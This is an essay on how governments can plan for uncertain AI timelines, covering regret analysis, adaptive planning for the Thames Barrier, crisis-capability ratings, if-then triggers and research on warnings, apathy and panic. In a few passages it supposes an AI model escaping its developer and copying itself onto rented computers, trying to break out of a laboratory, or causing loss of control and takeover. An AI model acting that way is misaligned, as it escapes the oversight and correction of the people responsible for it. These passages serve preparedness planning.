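Regret has an odder weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff criticised in 1954. Adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it prefers. Suppose someone adds a total shutdown of AI, with losses of 70, 70, 40 and 80 across the four futures, to the three original options. Its largest regret would be 70, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But because it does best in the sudden future, it raises the other options' regrets there. The largest regrets become 60 for waiting, 50 for general capacity and 55 for the plan for the fast case,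 which puts general capacity back in first place. This is a good reason to use regret to find a plan's weak points, and to be wary of using it to choose between plans.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

A government can choose its measures in stages. In adaptive pathways planning, planners map several sequences of measures, begin with steps that leave most of the sequences open, and agree on what they would have to observe before moving to the next step. Haasnoot (2019), of the Dutch water institute Deltares, recommends such maps for coastal planning because they show how one choice limits later ones and help planners find early steps they are unlikely to regret.

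London's flood defences are a well-documented case of planning without a forecast. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that close to keep storm tides out of the city. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, reports that pressure to build it followed a catastrophic flood in 1953, and that it opened about thirty years later and was expected to last until 2030. Its successor will probably have to last for generations, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. London will flood if engineers build too little, but building too much would waste billions on a structure that has no other use.

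The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan for the estuary in 2012 that deals with this in stages. The planners first needed a threshold, a point beyond which the present defences would no longer be good enough. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because engineers need time to maintain the gates. Officials can count closures to see how close they are to the limit, whatever anyone believes about the sea level in 2080.

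The planners also needed to know what they could do when the barrier approached its limit. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) describes four options: improve the barrier, add places to store flood water, build a new barrier, or build one with locks. The barrier with locks would close for ordinary high tides as well as storms, and it would have a second set of gates as a back-up and locks to let boats through. Higher walls upstream would also give the planners more time, because London could then rely on the barrier less often.

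With a threshold and a list of options, planners can count backwards:

latest decision date = date when the new defence is needed − time needed to plan and build it.

The agency expects to need a new arrangement by 2070 and intends to choose one by 2040, which leaves thirty years to put it in place. Until 2040, it can keep all the options open and continue learning.

Finally, the planners keep checking their assumptions. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials review the condition of the defences, the rate of sea level rise and the number of people and homes at risk every five years, and update the plan every ten. The first full update moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to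 2023*. The agency had originally favoured two options, but it kept all the options after a new economic review found that their costs and benefits were closer than it had thought.

Brand and Haigh's work was one reason for the earlier wall deadline. They simulated how often the barrier would close under many combinations of sea level rise, tides, storms and river flow. The agency had also allowed only five years to plan the upgrades downstream of the barrier, and it now allows ten to fifteen.

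So far the method seems to be working as intended. The plan's first dates were wrong, but officials noticed and could correct them without starting again. But in August 2026 The Greenwich Wire, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it is closing more often than they expected. A new one could take up to thirty years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

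Counting back thirty years from a completion date between 2050 and 2060 gives a decision date between 2020 and 2030. Part of that period has already passed, and a decision in 2040 would be too late to finish by 2060 unless construction were much faster. The report also estimated that closures would reach the agency's limit of 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the walls upstream. The agency says it is assessing its options, and it had already planned to reassess them by 2030. Even so, planners watching a slow and measurable change may have found out too late to act at the ideal time.

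Adaptive planning works only if the warning leaves enough time to prepare a response. This is easier for Londoners because the sea rises by millimetres a year, people agree on how to measure it, and engineers know how to build walls and gates. Someone planning for AI in the same way would have to track abilities that can change a great deal within a year, using tests that soon become too easy, and might have no proven defence to build when the warning came.

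### Preparing capabilities for many crises

Another method is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises. Suppose an AI model escapes from its developer and copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether any law would let it order the computers shut down, even if they don't know how likely such an escape is. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this systematically in a small pilot study published in August 2026.

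Their scenarios cover four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no distinctions and looked for one scenario to fit each combination. For biological threats, they distinguished between intended and unintended harm, between authorised and unauthorised use of the AI, and between AI that only a few people can use and AI that is widely available. That gives 8 scenarios per class (2 × 2 × 2), or 32 in all, though the paper also mentions totals of 28 and 29.

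This procedure is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever currently worries them. The United States once based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. The new procedure makes the choice of scenarios easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the threats and the distinctions.

In the study, a "capability" is an action paired with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each scenario, the raters asked whether the capability was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. The scales are deliberately coarse because a few raters can produce a reliable rough ranking more easily than a precise one.

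The researchers didn't add the ratings up into one score. They tested them against several rules a government might adopt, and calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability passed:

| Rule | What a capability has to do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need and help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
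| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost only in money and effort |
| No substitute | Help at least partly, with nothing that could replace it |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds, a government could start improving coordination before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

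The exception was the "decisive only" rule. Mobilising institutions met it in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system in use met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. This makes sense because nearly every crisis requires agencies to work together, but coordination rarely stops a crisis on its own.

The finding is very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and did so itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five require a capability to help only partly, so one that often helps a little is likely to rank well under all four. The only rule that requires much more produced a different order.

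Ranking capabilities separately can also hide how much they depend on one another. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them worked. A government that bought just the top three capabilities on the list might get almost nothing for its money. Mengesha and colleagues warn that having only part of a set of capabilities may be no better than having none of it.

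The raters also imagined how a "good-faith government" would use each capability. They counted lasting harm to the public as a side effect, but assuming good faith makes it easy to overlook a government that abuses its new powers. That possibility overturned the ranking in the regret example.

The pilot suggests that improvisation is least likely to work for loss of control and concentration of power. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could put together in time was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Health agencies and computer emergency teams already exist, but hardly any official's job involves shutting down an AI system that has escaped from its developer.

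Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and in allied countries. Both steps cost so little that they seem worth taking even if most of the pilot's ratings turn out to be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave open when governments should pay for the more expensive capabilities.

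### If-then commitments and triggers

An if-then commitment links a response to something people can observe. A company might promise that if tests show its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it won't release the model until independent testers have failed to get past its safeguards. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point. Several AI developers have voluntarily adopted such commitments, with mixed results.

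A promise to "take action if AI becomes dangerous" has little value unless it specifies which test counts, who runs it, who decides whether the model has passed the threshold, and who then has to act. A government also needs to settle its legal authority and budget in advance. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

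Disagreement about a threshold can also weaken cooperation. In laboratory games that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2014, players could avoid a shared catastrophe if they jointly contributed enough money. Groups often succeeded when they knew fairly precisely how much was needed. When the required sum was very uncertain, players were tempted to let others contribute, and groups almost always failed. Governments that can't agree on what makes an AI model dangerous may also struggle to cooperate.

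A trigger also has to go off early enough. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when some measure of its ability reaches a level *T*, that the measure doubles every *d* months, and that the response takes *L* months to prepare. Work on the response then has to start when the measure reaches

*T* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

One common measure is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a person. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 for research-like tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can complete tasks of 2,000 working hours, or about a year's work, and that the response takes two years to prepare. At seven months per doubling, the government should start preparing when AI can complete tasks of about 186 hours, or nearly five working weeks. If the doubling time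 fell to four months, it should start at about 31 hours, less than one working week.

These early triggers look far too cautious to anyone who judges AI by what it can do at the time. They also depend on an estimate of how fast AI is improving, so planners who use them still need some forecasting. Earlier triggers are also more likely to be false alarms. Planners can limit the harm from these by dividing the response, so that the first trigger starts only cheap work with a long lead time, such as drafting laws and training inspectors, and stricter measures wait for stronger evidence.

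Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any plan that assumes a distant transition if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger would be hard to apply because it depends on what counts as "substantially automated" and who decides. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research might mean that this trigger is about halfway to being met, or it might have little bearing on it.

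In the same report, Sarma and colleagues caution against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because no past milestone changed policy dramatically on its own. They think this is partly because people find it hard to specify thresholds in advance, argue about what each one means once it is reached, and can't foresee all the circumstances that should affect the response.

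The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review and officials then decide what to do. But a review can easily end with a decision to wait for the next review. The history is also weaker evidence against automatic responses than it might seem. When AI models began passing law examinations, no government had promised to respond, so none broke a commitment by carrying on as before. The episode shows that a milestone is unlikely to change policy by itself, which is a reason to attach a response to it beforehand.

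Legislators could also make action the default. A law might require safety tests for the most capable models as soon as an independent body confirms that a threshold has been crossed, unless parliament votes within thirty days to suspend the requirement. The tests would then start without a further vote, and opponents would have to win one to stop them. Because the threshold may be badly chosen, this works best for modest, easily reversed responses such as testing, and would be much more dangerous for emergency powers.

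### What depends on the timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide policies according to how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives, and suggest a different signal for each kind:

| Policy | Dependence on the timeline | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends and international forums | Useful on any timeline | Now |
| Safety research and better forecasting methods | Useful on any timeline | Now |
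| Support for AI research, computing infrastructure and training | Should continue on any timeline | Continuously |
| Security measures against dangerous abilities | Should assume one of the shorter plausible timelines | When tests show that a model has the ability, even before release |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Make sense only if the timeline is short | When the evidence points to early arrival |
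| Waiting to see how jobs change | Makes sense only if the timeline is long | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using support schemes set up beforehand |

Different dangers need different signals. A model that can help design a virus is dangerous as soon as someone can steal it, so its number of customers is a poor guide to when it needs protection. Unemployment depends on how many employers use AI and for what, which test scores don't measure. But waiting for economic evidence works only if jobs disappear over years. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within months, retraining might not help them, because there might be no comparable jobs left.

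"Useful on any timeline" is also too strong, since Sarma and colleagues accept that many of these preparations won't be ready if human-level AI arrives within one to four years. A testing institute that takes five years to set up can't help with a transition that happens in three. Planners should therefore also consider how quickly each measure starts to work. A government can name a lead agency for AI emergencies within weeks and train inspectors within a year or two, while a new international forum may take much longer to agree on anything.

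Monitoring also has to keep up with the pace of change. The Thames planners review their indicators every five years, which may already be a little too slow for tracking changes in a river. If AI can transform the world by the end of the 2020s, even annual reports will arrive too late for many decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously instead.

Some of the policies in the table are more controversial than their place in it suggests. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for American officials and treat continued American leadership in AI as a goal, so they count support for AI research as worthwhile whenever the transition comes. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI would probably escape human control could accept every date in their report and still oppose this policy, because it might bring that danger sooner. The policy is therefore robust to different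 timelines but not to different views of what AI will do when it arrives. Training government inspectors is easier to defend, since people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it both need to know what the latest models can do.

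## Why serious warnings often meet inaction

A trigger is useful only if somebody responds to it. In 1988 American health officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that can seep into cellars unnoticed. Testing was simple and cheap, and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but hardly anyone responded. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, treats this as public apathy. People underestimated how serious radon was and assumed their own homes had less of it than average.

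Before a warning can protect anyone, people normally have to notice it, believe it, feel that it matters to them, and act on it. The radon warning failed mostly because people didn't feel that it mattered to them. People sometimes skip a step, like the homeowner whose insurer required extinguishers, but a planner who considers each step separately can look for the weakest one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people notice a warning, 80 per cent of those believe it, 60 per cent of the believers feel it matters to them, and 20 per cent of those do something useful. About 9 per cent of the population then acts. A frightening campaign that raised the share of believers who feel it matters to them from 60 to 90 per cent would increase the total to 13 per cent. If giving people something practical to do raised the share of that group who act from 20 to 60 per cent instead,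 the total would be 26 per cent.

### Looking away

People may miss a warning because they avoid looking where they would find it. Economists call this the ostrich effect. In a 2016 study of American retirement savers, Nachum Sicherman and colleagues found that people logged in to their accounts 9.5 per cent less often after the stock market had fallen.

Genetic testing for Huntington's disease is a starker example. The disease is fatal and has no cure, and a test can tell people with an affected parent whether they will develop it. Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that fewer than 10 per cent of Americans at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Many of the others planned their careers and retirement as if they were healthy, so not knowing led them to make worse plans.

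Neither example shows that people avoid all bad news. Most of the savers kept checking their accounts, and a test for an incurable disease is less useful than a test for a curable one. But a minister who doesn't know what she would do about a dangerous AI model has a similar motive for leaving the report unread. A planner can make warnings harder to ignore by requiring a named official to publish a reply to each one within, say, sixty days. Sending a list of possible responses with the warning also helps.

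Warning signs that start small are easy to miss, even for people looking for them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, list "exponential growth bias" among the obstacles to public concern about AI. People tend to extend a curve as if it were a straight line. Suppose some ability doubles every seven months. Someone who saw the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every seven months will predict a nearly tenfold increase after five years, but the actual increase would be about 380-fold. Planners can reduce this error by reporting the latest score together with how long each doubling takes and what the next few would mean.

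### Waiting for other people to react

People often check a warning with others before believing it. In a 1990 review of decades of research on disaster warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded that people rarely act on the first warning they receive. They telephone a relative, look to see what the neighbours are doing, or turn to another channel. Mileti and Sorensen saw this as a normal part of deciding what to do. It delays action, but it also protects people from rumours and mistakes.

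Checking with others goes wrong when nobody else knows anything either. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, and then pumped smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone. Some sat with two actors who, as a textbook from Macmillan describes, looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. Others sat in groups of three real participants. The post *Bystander Apathy* gives the three reporting rates:

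| Who was in the room | Number tested | Smoke reported |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 24 people | 75% |
| One participant with two passive actors | 10 people | 10% |
| Three participants | 8 groups | 38% of groups |

The last row is the most surprising. If each of three people had an independent 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). But somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. Each person tried to look calm while glancing at the others, so each saw two calm faces and took them as a sign that nothing was wrong. Those who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had thought it was steam or came from the air conditioning. They had mostly persuaded themselves that there was no fire, so it would be wrong to say that they saw the danger and didn't care.

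In a second experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard someone having a seizure over an intercom. When they thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went to help before the seizure ended, but only 31 per cent did so when they thought four others were listening. Each could assume that someone else had already gone. Calm faces can't explain the result, because participants couldn't see the others. Those who didn't help probably believed there was an emergency but failed at the last step, acting on it.

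Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, he pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that AI has no such alarm and that people shouldn't expect one before it is too late.

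Events since then partly support him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, a milestone everyone has agreed to treat as a sign that human-level AI is close. People had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as such milestones. AI systems passed them all, but there was still no general agreement that human-level AI was near.

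But the comparison with the waiting room has limits. The students had a few minutes and hardly spoke, whereas people have argued publicly about AI for years. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is like several people in the waiting room standing up and shouting "fire". If others still do nothing, fear of embarrassment probably isn't the whole explanation.

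Crowds aren't always passive. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90 per cent of public conflicts. Intervention was most likely when the most people were present. But a street fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas evidence about AI is usually more ambiguous, like smoke from a vent that might be steam.

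Agreeing on a signal beforehand is therefore worthwhile even if the signal provides no new information, because officials then have permission to react together. Planners should also make warnings quick to confirm. Mileti and Sorensen recommended consistent messages from several trusted sources that specify who is in danger, what to do and by when. If an AI company and a government tester publish contradictory statements about the same model, most people will sensibly wait.

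Response time also has to include the time people spend checking the warning. In the earlier trigger example, a government that needed two years to prepare had to start when AI could complete tasks of about 186 hours. If officials first spend six months confirming the warning, they have to start checking when AI can complete tasks of about 103 hours.

### When a danger doesn't feel important

Someone can believe that millions of people may die and feel little about it, which the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues asked people to rate programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. Participants valued a programme more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion of people saved.

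A better-known experiment found that people gave more money when a charity appeal described a named, hungry girl than when it gave statistics about millions of people, but a larger replication published in 2023 found no such difference. This evidence is too weak to conclude that planners only need to replace their numbers with a story about one person.

In a 2019 study of views on extinction, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly all participants ranked extinction as the worst. Participants then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 per cent dead and extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad because it ends the human future should choose the second.

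Only about 23 per cent of participants considered extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, to about half when participants read a reminder of the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters when they read about a wonderful future that extinction would prevent. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths, and a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people already causes an enormous number of those.

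These people think extinction should be prevented. Their moral view may also be defensible, since not everyone agrees that lives which never begin count as a loss. The finding matters for planners who justify a policy by appealing to future generations. Most listeners won't make that part of the argument for themselves, so planners have to spell it out or rely on reasons that concern people alive today.

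Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health rather than about extinction. They argue that extinction campaigns have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about the everyday effects. However, their paper is a preprint, they run campaigns themselves, and greater concern may not lead to action. A campaign about jobs may also lead people to demand retraining, which would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

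### Fear with and without a remedy

Witte first set out her model of how people respond to frightening messages in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In this model people make two judgements. They first judge the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. The threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines what kind of response it is:

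| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None |
| High | Outweighs the threat | People control the danger by protecting themselves |
| High | Less than the threat | People control their fear by denying, avoiding or resenting the message |

If a homeowner believes that radon could kill her children and that a ventilation fan would remove it, she will buy the fan. But if she thinks nothing works, she may stop reading about radon or decide that scientists exaggerate. Witte adds that someone with moderate confidence in a remedy becomes more willing to use it as the threat grows, until a "critical point" where the threat begins to outweigh that confidence. Beyond that point, she suddenly gives up on the remedy and turns to managing her fear.

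The model suggests that reassurance is often the wrong response to public fear. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments told people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear plants, in which 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and another 43 per cent how accidents could be prevented and what radioactivity does.

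Witte classifies angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, which is questionable because a protest can control the danger by closing the reactor. This matters for AI because individuals can do little to protect themselves from a singularity-scale transition except through politics. A planner who read every protest as an emotional defence would misjudge the public badly.

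Much of the evidence on the model comes from experiments on health messages. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles with 248 independent samples and 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect size they used is

*d* = (average with the frightening message − average without it) / standard deviation.

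The overall effect was 0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of people who saw the frightening message scored above the average of the comparison group. Without any effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. The effect varied with the message:

| Kind of message | Effect size | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
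| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |

Witte's model gets some support here, since frightening messages worked about twice as well when they included a statement that the action was effective or that people could do it. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that messages without such a statement backfire, as their effect was smaller (0.21) but still positive. They also did not find the drop at high levels of fear that Witte's critical point might suggest. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although this comparison used only 21 samples and a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

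Later work gives mixed support for Witte's model. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons, many from the same experiments, with 19,736 participants. Messages worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they were capable of taking it made no detectable difference. Telling them that the action was ineffective also made no detectable difference, although Witte's model predicts that it would do harm. By contrast, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reported that threat and efficacy do depend on each other as the model predicts. That review included only six experiments, because it required each one to vary both threat and efficacy and to measure behaviour.

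All this evidence applies poorly to AI. A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement already knows that giving up would help, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it, so an experiment that leaves the remedy out of the message is quite different from a danger with no known remedy. Only 71 of the 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* included a measure of how afraid people felt, so the results can't show whether frightened people with nothing to do fall into denial. Effects on behaviour are also less certain than effects on opinion. Among the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding fear made no difference.

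The safest lesson for planners is to pair a warning with an action and explain why the action works. This is harder for AI than for tetanus, because nobody can honestly promise citizens that writing to their representatives will prevent an AI takeover. But a hospital manager can install backup power, and a legislator can fund inspectors. It makes sense to direct the most alarming warnings to people who can act on them effectively, and to give the general public a truthful account of what officials are doing and how to influence it.

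### Whether people have a limited stock of worry

If people can worry only so much, a warning about superintelligence might succeed at the expense of other warnings. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry". One piece of evidence is that Argentine farmers became less concerned about political risks as they became more concerned about the climate. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does rests on a similar idea. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

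Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

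Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If worry were limited, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
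| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first, +0.18, remains clearly significant after correction for the number of tests. The one decrease, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, was borderline significant and didn't reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. The results don't support the strong version of the complaint, and they fit the view defended in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* that one worry about AI often increases another.

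Five headlines and a questionnaire can't settle the whole dispute, because participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked. A newspaper, by contrast, has only one front page, and a parliament has limited time. Matthew Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention in a study of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that people who worried more about the virus didn't worry less about other threats, but that public attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus grew.

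Planners therefore have little reason to keep quiet about extreme risks for fear of using up the public's worry. They do have to compete for money, staff and legislative time, and measures that address several dangers at once have an advantage in that competition. For example, a law that protects employees who report safety problems is useful against both biased software and a model that escapes.

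### When doing nothing is reasonable

People sometimes have good reasons not to act on a warning. Suppose a voter could spend an evening campaigning for AI safety laws. She thinks the laws would be worth a million dollars to her personally, and that her effort has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether they pass. Her expected benefit from campaigning is then ten cents, so she could reasonably watch a film instead, even if she is well informed and very worried about AI.

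If she also cares about her 50 million fellow citizens, and the laws would be worth as much to each of them as to her, her evening has an expected value of five million dollars. But that figure depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure, and on her being right that the laws would help. Someone who doubts either can decline without being apathetic or in denial. Low perceived efficacy, as Witte calls it, may be an accurate view of one's own influence.

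Telling such people that the danger is even greater won't do much to make them act. Planners can instead make each person's effort achieve more, for example through organisations that combine many small contributions. Where possible, they can also use protections that don't rely on public concern. Seat belts in every car and deposit insurance at every bank protect people who have never thought about crashes or bank runs.

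Past false alarms are another good reason for doubt. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Presumably people there had learned to ignore the warnings. Mileti and Sorensen, however, thought false alarms do little damage if officials explain afterwards why the danger never came.

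How far to discount a warning depends on what responding would require. The earlier rule that a government should prepare when *p* × *b* exceeds *c* also applies to a household. If three in four tornado warnings are false, spending fifteen minutes in the cellar is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and may save the family's lives, but abandoning the house for a month on the same evidence would be foolish.

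People who have followed AI for a long time have heard many false alarms, including Good's forecast, so it is sensible to discount the next confidently predicted date. But those false alarms are a much weaker reason to discount measurements of what AI systems can do now, and they are no reason to refuse precautions that take little money or effort.

Forecasters can protect their credibility by stating probabilities and keeping a public record of them. If someone says there is a 20 per cent chance of a transition within five years and none comes, she hasn't raised a false alarm, although many people will remember the forecast as one. She will be easier to believe next time if she said beforehand what she would expect to see if no transition came.

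To learn why people are ignoring a warning, a planner can offer them a cheap measure that clearly works. If they accept it, they probably already believed the warning but saw nothing useful to do. The radon test was such an offer, and most households turned it down, which suggests that officials first had to convince people that radon was in their own cellars.

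## How often people panic, and what is mistaken for panic

Officials who have to warn the public often fear panic as much as apathy, and some withhold bad news because of that fear. Yet in more than seventy years of studying disasters, researchers have found very little selfish, self-defeating panic. Bank runs and empty supermarket shelves can look like panic, but they happen mostly because sensible people expect others to get there first, and telling those people to calm down does little good.

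### What disaster researchers find

In the early 1950s the American military wanted to know how civilians would react to nuclear or biological attack. According to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, this interest led to support for academic studies of peacetime disasters, including a large project at the University of Chicago. Enrico Quarantelli, a young sociologist who worked on it, later helped found the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware. Its teams went to the scenes of floods, earthquakes and explosions and asked people what they had done.

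*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) reports that most scholars think panic is rare, brief and usually limited to a handful of people. It adds that people flee in panic only if they think they can still escape, so sailors trapped in a sunken submarine don't. In a 1954 article, Quarantelli had suggested that people who panic also feel helpless and alone.

Wartime bombing is a harder test, because it went on for months. Before the Second World War, British psychiatrists expected air raids to cause millions of mental breakdowns, but this never happened. The sociologist Clarke (2002) cites an American survey that found little chaos in bombed German and Japanese cities, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

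In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a nightclub in Kentucky, killed 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied how the guests behaved, using survivors' statements to the police. According to Quarantelli's summary, Johnson found that most people cooperated instead of competing ruthlessly, and that their strong emotions didn't make them act foolishly. Some guests may even have died because they were loyal to their group. In the dining room where most of the victims died, parties that could split up while keeping the closest companions together had lower death rates.

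Johnson also studied a 1979 concert by the rock group The Who in Cincinnati, where 11 people died in a crush outside the doors. Newspapers called it a stampede, but a crush can kill people without anyone panicking, because people who lean forward at the back of a dense crowd can't see that others at the front have fallen.

People do sometimes become selfish in emergencies. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, argued that this happens because they come to believe that the usual rules of courtesy no longer apply and that everyone is entitled to compete, not because they lose their reason. If he is right, planners should try to keep some fair rule in force, such as a queue or a ration.

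On 7 July 2005 suicide bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in London, killing 52 people. Survivors on the trains waited in dark, smoky tunnels, and many thought they might still die. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher gathered accounts of what people there saw and did (Drury, 2025, *20 years since the London bombings*). Their 2009 article drew on accounts by more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Few of these people described selfish behaviour, and many more described strangers helping one another.

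Drury and Reicher explained in Scientific American that people who face a danger together begin to think of themselves as a group, which makes them more willing to help. They tested the idea in a computer simulation of a fire at an underground station and against real disasters. They suggest that "panic" describes the fear and helplessness of people on their own better than it describes crowds.

Survivors' accounts omit what the dead would have reported, and a survivor who shoved a stranger aside may not admit it. But the stranger would have good reason to mention it, so if shoving had been common, it should appear often in other people's accounts. Aguirre, Torres and colleagues (2011) avoided part of this problem when they studied the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people. They used police, legal and newspaper records to cover everyone in the building,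 including the dead, and sorted them into 179 groups. Such records can show who came together and who got out, but much less about what people were thinking.

Most of the field studies also come from the United States, and *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* advises caution about applying them to countries with different societies and politics. But Quarantelli's *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (1988) mentions similar work by scientists in Canada, Japan and parts of Western Europe.

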